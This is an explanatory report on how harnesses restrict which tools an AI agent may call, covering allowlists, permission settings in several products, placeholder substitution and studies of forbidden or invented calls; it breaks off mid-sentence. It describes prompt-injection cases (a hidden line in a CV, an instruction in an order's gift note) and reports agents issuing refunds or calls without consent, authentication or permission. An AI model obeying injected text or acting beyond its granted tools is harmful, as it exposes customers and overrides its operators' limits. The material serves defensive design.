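# Capability validation for tool-using AI agents: allowlists, blocked placeholders and checks on proposed actions

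## Where can a framework stop an agent's action?

A tool-using agent is a language model joined to a program that treats some of the model's output as requests to act. The program can carry out a request, such as looking up an order, sending an email or moving money, or reject it. Capability validation covers the checks that determine which actions the model can propose and which proposals go forward. A capability here is permission to use a tool, together with any limits on how the agent may use it.

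A harness is the program that builds the model's input, reads its output and runs the tools. Engineers call it a framework when it comes as ready-made code for others to build on. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database search or a call to a payment service.

### Tool definitions, tool calls and the loop

The model knows a tool only through its definition. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's current guide for developers, a definition consists mainly of a name, a description of when and how to use the function, and a schema that lists the arguments, their types and which of them a call must contain. The schema is in JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data. A definition for a refund tool might look like this:

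```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Return all or part of an order's price to the customer.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount_usd": {"type": "number"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_usd"]
  }
}
```

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model receives the tool's schema and, later, the result, but never the implementation, which here is the code that moves the money. OpenAI's service inserts tool definitions as text into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input, so they take up space there.

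A tool call is also text. OpenAI's description of the harmony response format, which its gpt-oss models use, includes a complete example. The model writes a short header addressing the message to a function named `get_current_weather`, the word "json" to give the data type, the arguments `{"location":"San Francisco"}`, and a marker that ends the call. The software running the model stops generating at that marker, before anything looks up the weather. Developers who use a model through a company's interface don't see the markers and instead receive a record with a name and arguments. In either form, the call is only a proposed action until something runs it.

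The agent loop turns a model's proposals into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles the instructions, the tool definitions and the conversation so far. Software converts this text into tokens, which are numbered pieces of text from the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens, and software converts them back into text. If the result is a message to the user, the turn ends. If it contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the earlier input and queries the model again. One turn can repeat this loop hundreds of times.

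According to Anthropic, the model "never runs anything on its own", so the developer's harness can check each call before running it. Sample code in OpenAI's guide does this by matching the name in the call against two known functions, `get_weather` and `send_email`, and raising an error for any other. However, Anthropic's own servers run the calls for some tools, including web search and code execution, and the developer's program usually sees those calls only after they have finished. A check in the harness comes too late for them, but the developer can still choose whether to enable the tools.

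### A support agent with four tools

For example, a shop's customer-support harness can run four tools, which make up its registered set. The shop opens two kinds of session with customers, triage and billing, each with its own permissions.

| Tool | What it does | Triage session | Billing session |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_orders` | finds a customer's orders | permitted | permitted |
| `issue_receipt` | sends a receipt for an order | permitted | permitted |
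| `issue_refund` | returns money to the customer | forbidden | permitted up to 100 dollars |
| `delete_customer` | erases a customer's account | forbidden | forbidden |

The permitted set is the tools that policy lets the agent use in the current session or step. It contains two tools in triage and three in billing. The visible set is the tools whose definitions appear in the model's current input. The two sets can differ, because a careless builder might paste all four definitions into every session and leave the model to judge which tools to use.

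Suppose a customer opens a triage session and writes that order 1042 arrived broken and that she would like her 40 dollars back. The harness puts the shop's instructions, the tool definitions and her message together and sends them to the model. The model writes a call to `search_orders` with the order number. The harness recognises the name, runs the search and appends what it finds: one lamp, 40 dollars, delivered on Tuesday. On the second pass the model writes this:

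```json
{"name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "1042", "amount_usd": 40}}
```

The order exists and the amount is right. In a billing session the same call would be within the rules, but this is triage, and the shop's policy forbids it. There are four points at which the shop's software could have prevented the refund or still can, in the order in which they come:

1. The input the model receives. The harness can leave out the definition of `issue_refund`, and can replace the name where it turns up in other text, so that the model has less occasion to write it.
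2. The tokens the model may write. The software that generates the text can rule out, token by token, any continuation that would spell a forbidden name.
3. The finished proposal. Once the call is complete and before anything runs, code or a second model can compare its name and arguments with the session's policy and refuse it.
4. The execution. The payment service can turn the request down when it arrives, because this session has no right to make refunds or because the order has changed since the model read about it.

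If the shop stops the call at the third point, the conversation can continue. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that works this way, for agents that work on a user's own machine. The harness allows each proposal, denies it, or asks a person to decide. After a denial, it adds a message about the denial to the model's input in place of the tool's result. The shop's model could read such a message on its next pass and tell the customer that the billing team will take over.

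Existing guidance places checks at several of these points. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends constraining the model's arguments to the schema as it generates them, checking every call against a policy at a gateway between the agent and its tools, and validating parameters again in the tool's code.

### Why a model proposes something forbidden

Models make mistakes with real tools. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) ran a policy checker called FORGE alongside agents on τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. FORGE denied 153 calls in 131 of 1,368 retail trials and 93 calls in 68 of 600 airline trials, so roughly one trial in ten contained a proposed call that broke the rules. The largest group, 85 calls, came from agents that tried to act before they had the information or consent they needed. In retail, they had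 not checked that a product was available (29 calls), obtained the customer's confirmation (27) or authenticated the customer (18). Another 42 denials concerned airline reservations that did not qualify for cancellation. Like the 40-dollar refund, these calls looked like sensible service but the policy forbade them. The agent still completed the task in 82.4% of the retail trials with a denial and 76.5% of the airline ones.

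A model may also call a tool that does not exist, such as `refund_customer`. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, attributes this to habits from training, so that a model that has seen `delete_file` many times will readily produce `wipe_disk`. He gave ten hosted models 60 prompts each, written to provoke faulty calls, under two arrangements. When the prompt described the tools and a parser accepted whatever JSON came back, the models wrote 34 calls to fabricated tools. When the provider's interface received the tool definitions as schemas and constrained the output to them, the models wrote 3, all from two small open models. Large models can make this error too, since one with 675 billion parameters also wrote `wipe_disk`. The prompts were adversarial, so the counts do not give a rate for normal use. Part of the difference between the arrangements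 also comes from models making no call at all. Under the schema arrangement, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no call on 70% and 75% of the prompts, respectively.

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) used a milder test. Models were given no tools and asked questions that only a tool could answer, such as the current time in a named place, and a second model judged whether each answer relied on a made-up tool. Qwen2.5-7B made up a tool in 34.8% of cases, Llama 3.1-8B in 62.5%, and the larger and newer Qwen3-32B in 5.1%, or 8.8% with its reasoning mode on. When the team trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason before using tools, its rate rose to 90.2%. All of these are open models well behind the current frontier, and the wide spread in their rates is a reason not to apply any one figure to another model.

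Definitions of an invented tool call differ, and the difference matters for a harness. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) counts a call as fabrication when its tool is outside the set available in the current configuration, $\hat t \notin \mathcal{T}(c)$, and as misselection when the tool is available but wrong for the task. Iyer compares the name with every tool the harness has registered, and puts a real tool that the model was not supposed to use at that step in a separate class. If the shop's triage sessions make only two other tools available, a call to `issue_refund` is a fabrication by the first definition and a real tool out of bounds by Iyer's. Iyer's distinction is safer for someone building a harness, because a lookup in the registered set finds working code behind `issue_refund` and none behind the invented `refund_customer`. A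 call to `refund_customer` can therefore move money only if the harness matches it to a real tool. Iyer tested a router that accepts near-misses in spelling, and it turned some invented names into calls to real tools.

Some authors use the word "hallucination" even more broadly. *StateMirror* (2026) found at least one hallucinated tool call in 1,931 of 4,398 runs by coding agents (43.9%), and in 32.3% of the runs that solved their task. It counts calls that rest on wrong assumptions about the environment, many of which would count as ordinary mistakes in this report, so its figures do not measure how often models invent names.

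Prompt injection is text that an adversary puts in material the agent reads, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve him for interview. In the shop, an adversary could put such a line in an order's gift note. `search_orders` returns the note along with the price and the delivery date, the harness appends all of it to the input, and the model's next call may follow the instruction in the note.

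The post compares this problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. That attack became rare once developers used databases' ability to keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix the problem completely. He therefore advises designers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker can directly use every tool the agent can reach, and to rely on deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. For the shop, the worst case is a few stray receipts and leaked order details if triage sessions can really run only two tools, but it includes deleted accounts if they can run all four.

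### What an instruction in the prompt can do

The easiest remedy would be to add a sentence to the shop's instructions: "Do not issue refunds in triage sessions." OpenAI's guide recommends stating in the system prompt when to use each function and when not to, and a capable model will usually comply. But this sentence only adds tokens to the model's input, which changes how likely the model is to write `issue_refund`. No code enforces it, so if the model writes the call anyway and the harness has no other check, the refund goes out.

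*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a model can cite a rule when it has no tools and break it when it does. Under an identical prompt, with a limit of 1,000 dollars per transaction, a model without tools declined a transfer of 2,000 dollars and cited the limit. With a transfer tool, it wrote calls that broke the policy. In one category of scenarios, Llama 3.1 attempted prohibited calls 82% of the time in an environment that blocked them. In an environment that let them through, 41% of the scenarios ended in a completed violation. These percentages come from an old model and a single category, so they are weak evidence about newer agents. But regardless of the model's age, code can block a prohibited call before any money moves, as it did in the first environment, whereas the second relied on the prompt alone.

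Yin and colleagues found that instructions only marginally reduced how often models invented tools. Jin and colleagues designed their harness on the assumption that natural-language instructions are not a reliable security boundary and that the model is an unreliable decision-maker that others may manipulate. AWS lists tool permissions enforced only by the agent's own reasoning as a common fault of agent systems.

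Codex has both a written rule and an enforced one. According to Bolin, its harness places a message near the start of the input that tells the model which folders it may write to, whether it has network access and when to ask the user for permission. Codex also runs its shell tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands. The message helps the model avoid attempts that would fail, and the sandbox applies even if the model ignores the message. The sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools that a user connects from outside servers must enforce their own limits.

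## How does an allowlist decide which tools a model may propose?

Code can enforce a rule about tools only if the rule is in a form that code can check, and the simplest such form is a list of names. An allowlist is a list of what the shop permits, and the harness refuses everything absent from it. A denylist is a list of what the shop refuses, and the harness permits everything absent from it. Where a harness uses both, the permitted set $P$ is the registered tools that are on the allowlist, minus those on the denylist:

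$$P = (R \cap A) \setminus D$$

$R$ is the set of registered tools, $A$ the allowlist and $D$ the denylist. The shop has four registered tools. The triage allowlist contains `search_orders` and `issue_receipt`, the billing allowlist adds `issue_refund`, and a shop-wide denylist contains `delete_customer`. The formula therefore permits two tools in triage and three in billing.

The denylist removes nothing in either calculation, because neither allowlist contains `delete_customer`. If someone adds that name to the billing allowlist by mistake, the subtraction still removes it. The intersection with $R$ removes names with no code to run, such as a misspelt name or the name of a tool that the shop has retired. Lists of names can't express billing's 100-dollar limit, which needs a check on the arguments of the finished proposal.

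Codex reaches tools on outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which a harness requests a server's list of tools and then calls them by name. Each server has an allowlist called `enabled_tools` and a denylist called `disabled_tools`. Codex applies the allowlist first and then the denylist. A sample configuration in OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* enables `open` and `screenshot` for a browser server and disables `screenshot`, which leaves only `open`.

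### What happens to a fifth tool

Suppose a developer registers `export_customers`, which downloads the shop's whole customer list for the marketing department, and doesn't touch the lists. The result depends on how the shop wrote its rules:

| Session | Rule | Permitted with four tools | Permitted with five tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | allowlist: `search_orders`, `issue_receipt` | those two | the same two |
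| Triage | denylist: `issue_refund`, `delete_customer` | `search_orders`, `issue_receipt` | those two and `export_customers` |
| Billing | allowlist: `search_orders`, `issue_receipt`, `issue_refund` | those three | the same three |
| Billing | denylist: `delete_customer` | `search_orders`, `issue_receipt`, `issue_refund` | those three and `export_customers` |

With four tools, the allowlist and the denylist give the same result. With five, the denylist lets a customer's chat session reach the whole customer list, although nobody decided that it should. The allowlist also blocks harmless new tools, such as one that tracks parcels, until someone lists them. A tool missing from the allowlist is easy to notice because the agent can't do something it should, but a tool missing from the denylist may go unnoticed until the agent exports the customer list.

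Whoever runs an MCP server can add tools to it, so the registry can grow without any action by the shop. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes an extension to MCP in which the program that hosts the agent keeps a closed allowlist for each server and applies it before any call. An allowlist that contains a wildcard is no longer closed. In the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the entry `mcp__github__get_*` matches every tool on the `github` server whose name starts with `get_`, including any added later. Anthropic limits this risk by accepting wildcards in allow rules only after the name of a specific server, so a lone `*` has no effect.

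### Visible, callable and approved in advance

Documentation often uses the word "allow" for three different settings: whether the model can see a tool, whether the harness will let a call to that tool go ahead, and whether it will do so without asking a person. Course slides from UT Austin similarly distinguish between what an agent can touch and when it must ask, and treat prompt fatigue, in which people tire of approval requests, as a problem with when it must ask.

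GitLab, a software development platform, combines the three settings into three modes for its own agents. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, which describes a beta feature, a tool set to Always Allow runs without a prompt. For a tool set to Always Ask, the agent pauses and the user sees a card with the tool's name, a description of the action and buttons to approve or reject it. The agent can't see a tool set to Always Deny and receives an error if its plan needs that tool anyway. In the shop's billing session, `search_orders` would suit Always Allow, `issue_refund` Always Ask and `delete_customer` Always Deny.

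The Claude Agent SDK separates availability (whether a tool appears in the model's context) from permission (whether a call goes ahead once the model attempts it), but its option names can mislead. Anthropic's *Claude에 사용자 정의 도구 제공*, the Korean edition of the same guide, explains which of the two each option affects. The `tools` option changes the availability of built-in tools and has no effect on MCP tools. `allowed_tools` changes permission only, so a tool absent from it stays visible. A bare tool name in `disallowed_tools`, such as `Bash`, removes the tool from the context. A narrower entry, such as `Bash(rm *)`, leaves the tool visible and denies only matching calls, so the model may waste a turn attempting one.

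| Setting | Can the model see the tool? | Can a call go ahead? | Does a person have to approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab: Always Allow | yes | yes | no |
| GitLab: Always Ask | yes | yes | yes |
| GitLab: Always Deny | no | no | does not arise |
| Anthropic: name in `allowed_tools` | yes | yes, with a few exceptions | no |
| Anthropic: name absent from `allowed_tools` | yes | depends on other rules and the mode | depends on other rules and the mode |
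| Anthropic: bare name in `disallowed_tools` | no | no | does not arise |
| Anthropic: `Bash(rm *)` in `disallowed_tools` | yes | not if it matches | does not arise for matching calls |

`allowed_tools` is therefore a list of calls approved in advance, not an allowlist in the formula's sense. If the shop's developer lists only `search_orders` and `issue_receipt`, the model can still see and propose `issue_refund`. Whether the refund goes out depends on the order in which the SDK applies its rules.

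### Which rule takes priority

Anthropic lists six steps for each call:

1. Hooks, which are pieces of the developer's own code, can deny the call or pass it on. Even if a hook returns "allow", the SDK still applies the deny and ask rules.
2. A matching deny rule ends the matter, and the call doesn't run.
3. A matching ask rule sends the call to `canUseTool`, a function that the developer writes, typically to ask a person.
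4. The permission mode applies. In `bypassPermissions` mode, the SDK approves almost every call that gets this far.
5. A matching allow rule, including one from `allowed_tools`, approves the call.
6. `canUseTool` decides whatever remains. In `dontAsk` mode the SDK skips the function and denies the call.

The SDK checks the permission mode before the allow rules, so `allowed_tools` can't restrict `bypassPermissions`. In that mode, the SDK still approves shell commands and file edits from an agent with only `Read` on the list, and it would approve the refund from the shop's triage agent. A deny rule for `issue_refund` would stop the call in every mode, because the SDK applies deny rules at the second step, before it checks the mode. The shop could also leave the tool out of the server it connects to triage sessions.

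For a locked-down agent, Anthropic recommends combining `allowed_tools` with `dontAsk`. This comes close to an allowlist, but calls that would need no approval in the default mode, including read-only shell commands and file reads inside the working directory, still run whether or not the developer lists them. To remove those tools, a developer has to deny them by name.

These options also change meaning between versions. A May 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* described both lists as controlling approval, not availability, but according to the current documentation, a bare name in the deny list also hides a built-in tool. A builder should therefore test a configuration by inspecting the tool definitions that reach the model and by attempting a forbidden call.

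Codex has separate settings for permission and approval. `enabled_tools` and `disabled_tools` determine which of a server's tools the agent gets, and each tool's approval mode determines how Codex handles approval of its calls. Codex uses "allow" differently for shell commands. In OpenAI's *Rules*, an `allow` rule lets a command run outside the sandbox without a prompt, a `prompt` rule makes Codex ask each time, and a `forbidden` rule blocks the command. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest.

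A refusal overrides everything else in all of these systems, but they resolve conflicts between "allow" and "ask" differently. In Codex's command rules and the Claude Agent SDK, "ask" overrides "allow". Docker's *Permissions* gives the order as deny, allow, ask, so a call that matches both an allow and an ask pattern would run without a prompt. Someone who copies rules unchanged from one product to another could therefore lose a confirmation step.

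### Lists that depend on role

The triage and billing lists differ because the sessions have different roles. GitLab looks up the rules for the user's role and for the tool's category, which is read, write or delete. An administrator can set rules for a group of projects, and a project can override them only with equal or stricter ones, so a project's maintainer can't grant an agent something that the group's owner refused. If the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent receives no tools.

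The default matters as much as the rules. GitLab's documentation gives Always Allow as the default for reading and Always Ask for writing and deleting, but it also gives Always Allow as the default for any tool without a rule. These defaults conflict for a new deletion tool, so an administrator should set its mode explicitly. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a main agent can hand work to subagents, which can each have their own lists. According to Anthropic, a subagent with neither list inherits every tool available to subagents. If the shop built its agent this way, a subagent that only writes receipts could inherit the refund tool from a billing session because nobody had filled in its lists.

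Rules that allow or block tools by category depend on correct labels. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex can disable tools that a connected app labels as destructive. But a label doesn't restrict what the tool's code does, and Anthropic warns that a tool marked read-only can still write to disk. A team that relies on labels from an outside server is trusting whoever wrote them, whereas an allowlist of names at least requires someone on the team to consider each tool.

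### Lists that change during a run

A tool that is acceptable at one step may be premature at another. Premature calls were the largest group of calls that FORGE, a policy checker, denied. A harness can prevent some of these calls by withholding a tool until an earlier step has succeeded.

Microsoft's *Controlling tool availability* describes experimental functions for this purpose in Microsoft Agent Framework, `add_tools` and `remove_tools`, which are available only in Python. In Microsoft's example, an agent starts with only `get_record`. When the agent fetches a record, `get_record` adds `update_record` to the list, and the model receives the new tool on the next pass through the loop. The shop could likewise start a billing session with `search_orders` and `issue_receipt`, then add `issue_refund` once a search has found an order.

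A change to the list takes effect only on the next pass. A model can request several calls in one batch, and the framework runs all of them before it sends the model the new list. If the shop has a `close_case` tool whose code removes `issue_refund` from the list, and the model requests both tools together, the refund still runs. To revoke permission immediately, the shop needs a check on each call.

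The list also resets to its original state at the start of every run, which in Microsoft's example means every turn of the conversation. This default is safe, but it makes the agent repeat the search when the customer replies. The presence of `issue_refund` on the list shows only that some search succeeded, not that the refund is for the order the search found. Microsoft therefore adds code that compares the record in the proposed update with the last one fetched.

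### Fitting the list to the task

Someone has to write allowlists, and a general-purpose agent may face tasks that nobody planned for. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) tried to generate a list for each task automatically. They used OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that by default offers at least 15 tools in every session, including a shell. An agent typically uses only one of them to summarise a document.

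Their system, AgentWarden, first assigns the session to one of six task types. A small model infers the type from the user's first message. If its confidence is below 0.7, the session gets a list of read-only tools, which happened in about 12% of sessions. AgentWarden then writes the permitted tools into the agent's instructions and puts the others on OpenClaw's denylist, which applies even if the model tries to use them. A separate component reads each of the model's tool calls and can block it before OpenClaw runs it.

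Sidik and Rokach used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to choose the list for each task type. The policy takes the task type and a level of trust and outputs a yes or no for each of 17 tools. They defined its reward as

$$\text{reward} = 1.0\,U - 0.3\,(1 - \mathrm{SER}) - 5.0\,B$$

$U$ is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. SER, the skill economy ratio, is the number of tools the agent used divided by the number it was offered. $B$ is the number of calls that AgentWarden blocked. One blocked call therefore cancels the reward from five completed tasks. After the policy has chosen, fixed rules always withhold the two tools that start further agents from the model, and they allow the shell only at a high level of trust. In the formula at the start of this section, training produces $A$, while people still write $D$.

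Task-specific lists cut the number of tools offered for summarising by 73%. In a comparison over 100 tasks, agents were offered an average of 13.0 tools without AgentWarden, 5.8 with hand-written lists for each task type and 4.5 with the learned policy. They used about one tool in every case. Most of the reduction came from the hand-written lists. The learned policy failed in production testing because both saved versions offered only `memory_search`, whatever the task, and AgentWarden had to fall back on the hand-written lists. Sidik and Rokach attribute this failure to training in a simulated environment that rewarded a high SER. An agent that is offered only one tool and always uses it has a perfect SER, even if it can't read the document it has to summarise.

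Shorter allowlists did little against prompt injection. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 injection cases, attacks succeeded in 90.3% of cases without AgentWarden and 88.9% with it, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 90.7% to 89.7%. Sidik and Rokach attribute this to attacks arriving in tool results, while AgentWarden governs calls. But an injected instruction usually needs a call to do harm, so a more likely reason is that the attacks used tools the tasks required. An assistant that pays bills needs a payment tool, and an attacker's payment goes through the same tool. In the banking part of the benchmark, attacks succeeded in 92.4% of cases both with and without AgentWarden.

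### Tool search needs the same list

Large tool sets cause problems even when every tool is permitted. Anthropic estimates that 50 definitions can take up 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, and finds that models choose tools less accurately once more than 30 to 50 are loaded. Tool search avoids this by withholding most definitions until the agent searches for them. The agent starts with a summary of the available tools. When it searches, the harness compares its query with tool names and descriptions and loads up to five matches by default. GitHub describes a similar arrangement for Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent, which can see that the unloaded tools exist and roughly what they do.

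Tool search lets the model add to the tools it can see. If the shop filters only the definitions it loads at the start of a triage session, but the search index covers the whole registry, the model can search for "return money to customer" and receive the definition of `issue_refund`. The harness must therefore apply the permitted set to the index and the summary. An approval list such as `allowed_tools` in the Claude Agent SDK doesn't do this, because it leaves unlisted tools available and tool search applies to all registered tools.

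The harness should also filter out forbidden tools before it ranks the matches. If it picks the five best matches from the whole registry and then discards the forbidden ones, the model can end up with no tools. This happens when all five are payment tools that triage sessions can't use, even if a permitted tool ranked sixth.

Loaded tool definitions also stay in the input. Copilot CLI keeps them for the rest of the conversation, and the Claude Agent SDK keeps them until it compacts the messages in which the agent found them. If a customer's conversation moves from billing to triage, the shop has to remove the definition of `issue_refund` from both the index and the input.

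### Filtering at discovery and again at the call

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, built a proxy, a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers. Every tool in the proxy's registry has at least one tag, such as "payments" or "analytics". Every agent presents a signed token containing its role, and a policy file maps each role to the tags it may use. When the agent asks for the list of tools, the proxy returns only those with a permitted tag, and it checks the tag again under the same policy before it forwards a call.

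To compare this filter with written instructions, Uppala assembled 507 tools in the style of real services and wrote 200 tasks designed to tempt an agent into using a tool outside its role. The tasks fall into four groups of 50. Some ask for the forbidden operation directly, some imply it, some claim special authority, and some begin with a harmless request that leads to a forbidden one. Three models attempted every task under three conditions. In one they saw the tools of both the permitted and the forbidden domain, between 71 and 182 in all, with no rule. In another they saw the same tools and a prompt that listed the permitted names and forbade all others. In the last they saw only the tools that the proxy returned. The figures give the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool:

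| Model | All tools, no rule | All tools, allowlist in the prompt | Tools filtered by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Uppala acknowledges that the zeros follow from the design, so they are not a measured success rate. The middle column is more informative. A complete allowlist, written in the prompt with an explicit prohibition, still failed in 4% to 37% of these tasks. Claims of authority were especially effective against Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of the tasks that included them when it had no rule and 22% when it had one.

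The figures probably overstate how often such a prompt would fail in use, because the test forced the models to call a tool on every task, even when they would otherwise have made no call. In another test, Uppala allowed the models to make no call and gave them 100 requests that the agent's permitted tools couldn't satisfy. Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call on 99% of them, both with the allowlist in the prompt and with the proxy. None of the three models is a current frontier model, and Uppala tried only one wording of the prompt.

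The same test shows how models behave when the right tool is missing. With the filtered list, Qwen made no call on 86% of the impossible requests, up from 35% with the prompt alone, but Llama made no call on only 29%, up from 13%. In the other 71%, Llama called a tool even though no permitted tool could do the job. In the shop, a triage agent without a refund tool might send the customer a receipt instead. The allowlist would have worked as intended, but the customer would still have a broken lamp and no refund. It would help to tell the model in its input that refunds go through the billing team.

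Filtering the tool list raised Llama's success rate from 73.6% to 82.1% on 140 ordinary requests that the agent was entitled to make, but lowered Qwen's from 59.3% to 48.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on fewer than 20% in every condition, so its results are of little use for judging whether filtering reduces success. The proxy did not refuse any permitted calls that the models attempted. On a single machine, it added a median of 1.5 milliseconds to each request for the tool list. Uppala estimates that writing an allowlist for 500 tools into the prompt instead would take about 25,000 tokens per request.

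The proxy's guarantee holds only if the tags are correct and nobody has forged a token. The guarantee also doesn't cover an agent that passes work to another agent with wider permissions, so the shop would have to check a triage agent's access to a billing agent as carefully as its access to `issue_refund`.

Uppala included a check at the call because a model can still invent a tool name that the proxy never returned, or be led to write one by prompt injection. The model may also find the name in the conversation history. If the shop moves a customer from billing to triage, the harness can drop `issue_refund` from the tool list, but the earlier refund calls remain in the history that the model reads.

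## How are forbidden tool names hidden before the model generates?

A forbidden name such as `issue_refund` can reach the model through five parts of its input, and dropping the tool's definition clears only one of them:

| Part of the input | How `issue_refund` gets there | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | the harness includes the definition | leaving the definition out |
| System prompt | the shop's instructions mention the tool | editing the instructions or replacing the name |
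| Earlier calls | the agent made refunds while the session was in billing | replacing the name or summarising the history |
| Tool results | an order note or help article contains the name | replacing the name in each result |
| Error messages | the harness repeats the name of a rejected call | a fixed message that leaves the name out |

A forbidden tool's name can also remain in a definition that the shop keeps, for example if the description of `issue_receipt` includes an instruction to send a receipt after `issue_refund`.

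Error messages that repeat forbidden tool names are easy to overlook. *EnvACE* (2026) includes a tool-simulation prompt with a template for calls to unavailable tools. The template inserts the rejected name into the message "tool name '<name>' is not found" and asks the model to use the tools provided. This helps when the model has misspelled a tool's name, but after a forbidden call it adds another copy of the forbidden name to the input.

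### Replacing the name with a marker

A blocked placeholder is a neutral marker that the harness puts in place of a forbidden tool name in the model's input. The term has no settled definition, and the procedure below is a design pattern, not an established standard. LiteLLM, a proxy for requests to language models, has a related feature called *Tool Permission Guardrail*, which compares tool names with allow and deny rules. It can run on the input before the model call, and the operator can set it to "block" or "rewrite" disallowed tools.

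For a triage session, the shop's harness could work as follows:

1. It takes the session's permitted set and leaves out the definition of every other tool.
2. It collects all the names of the forbidden tools, including names with a server prefix, retired names and nicknames from the shop's own documents.
3. It replaces each whole name, longest first, with a fixed marker such as `[TOOL_UNAVAILABLE]` in everything else the model will read.
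4. It keeps the marker out of the registered set, so that a call to `[TOOL_UNAVAILABLE]` finds no code and fails.
5. It logs which names it replaced, and where, in a file that the model can't read.

The harness has to repeat the third step for every new tool result and error message, because each one is added to the model's input on the next pass through the loop.

Suppose the refund tool also has the full name `payments.issue_refund` and the retired name `refund_order`, and the triage prompt contains these lines:

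```text
Look up the order with search_orders before you reply.
Only billing agents may use payments.issue_refund.
Older notes call this tool refund_order.
If money is due, pass the case to the billing team.
```

After substitution, the model reads this:

```text
Look up the order with search_orders before you reply.
Only billing agents may use [TOOL_UNAVAILABLE].
Older notes call this tool [TOOL_UNAVAILABLE].
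If money is due, pass the case to the billing team.
```

The log records `payments.issue_refund` for the second line and `refund_order` for the third. An engineer can use the log to find out why the agent misunderstood an instruction.

The harness replaces longer names first because one name can contain another. If it replaced `issue_refund` first, the second line would contain `payments.[TOOL_UNAVAILABLE]`, which would no longer match the longer name, and the text would still reveal that a payments server exists. The harness also matches only whole names. Otherwise, if one of the nicknames were `refund`, "refunded" would become "[TOOL_UNAVAILABLE]ed".

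Some tool names are also ordinary words. For example, a sample LiteLLM configuration denies a tool called `Read`. Replacing that word throughout a prompt would damage an instruction such as "Read the customer's message first", so the harness should replace such names only where they must refer to the tool, such as in the name field of a recorded call.

Two servers can also offer tools with the same name. Iyer found `read_file` in the published tool lists of both a filesystem server and a Slack server. A harness that forbids one and permits the other has to identify the forbidden tool by both server and name when replacing it, or it will hide the permitted tool too.

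Substitution works poorly for agents that edit text. If a coding agent opens a source file containing `issue_refund`, reads the marker instead and saves its edited version, the marker ends up in the shop's code. Substitution is also unnecessary in the triage prompt above, since the shop could delete the second and third lines. It is most useful for text that the shop can't edit in advance, such as earlier calls and tool results.

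### One marker or several

Using the same marker for every hidden tool reveals the least about them. If the harness writes `[TOOL_UNAVAILABLE]` for both `issue_refund` and `delete_customer`, the model can't tell how many tools are missing or which one each mention refers to. This can make a history hard to follow. If the agent called one hidden tool, got an error and then called another, the record looks like two attempts with the same tool.

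Separate markers, such as `[BLOCKED_TOOL_1]` and `[BLOCKED_TOOL_2]`, let the model tell the hidden tools apart, but also let it count them, and the surrounding text may show what each one does. For example, a recorded call to `[BLOCKED_TOOL_1]` with the arguments `order_id` and `amount_usd` is recognisably a refund. A triage agent rarely needs to distinguish between tools it can't use, so a shared marker is the better default.

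With either kind, the harness must never apply the mapping in reverse to the model's output. If it turned `[BLOCKED_TOOL_1]` back into `issue_refund` before running a call, the model could use the marker to call the refund tool.

A marker in a recorded call must also follow the provider's rules for tool names. Earlier calls usually appear in the input as structured records with a name field, and a provider may reject the whole request if that field is malformed. According to the *Agents* entry in the change log of OpenClaw, the personal agent that Sidik and Rokach used, malformed tool names in saved sessions led to repeated HTTP 400 errors, the standard response to an invalid request. OpenClaw now checks each name's syntax and length, and whether the tool is registered, before it saves a call and again when it replays one.

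Square brackets are therefore risky in a name field, even if they are harmless in ordinary text. A marker with only letters and underscores, such as `unavailable_tool`, is less likely to cause an error, but a builder should still test it with each provider. A check like OpenClaw's would also reject the marker as unregistered, so the harness would have to run that check before substituting the marker. The harness could instead replace the old calls with plain text, such as "The billing team has refunded 40 dollars for order 1042."

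### Does forbidding a tool by name make its use more likely?

If the shop wrote "Do not use `issue_refund`" in the prompt instead of using substitution, it would have to rely on the model to follow the instruction. 4D's *Tech Tip* (2026), advice for users of the 4D development platform, recommends removing a tool before the model call to avoid that reliance. Some researchers have also found that a prohibition can backfire because it shows the model the forbidden word.

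Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 questions that each had one expected answer of a single word. One version of each question asked only for a one-word answer. The other added an instruction not to use the expected word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana measured the probability that the model would answer with that word, $P_0$ without the prohibition and $P_1$ with it, and sampled 16 answers to each question. The chance of a forbidden answer rose with $P_0$ along this curve:

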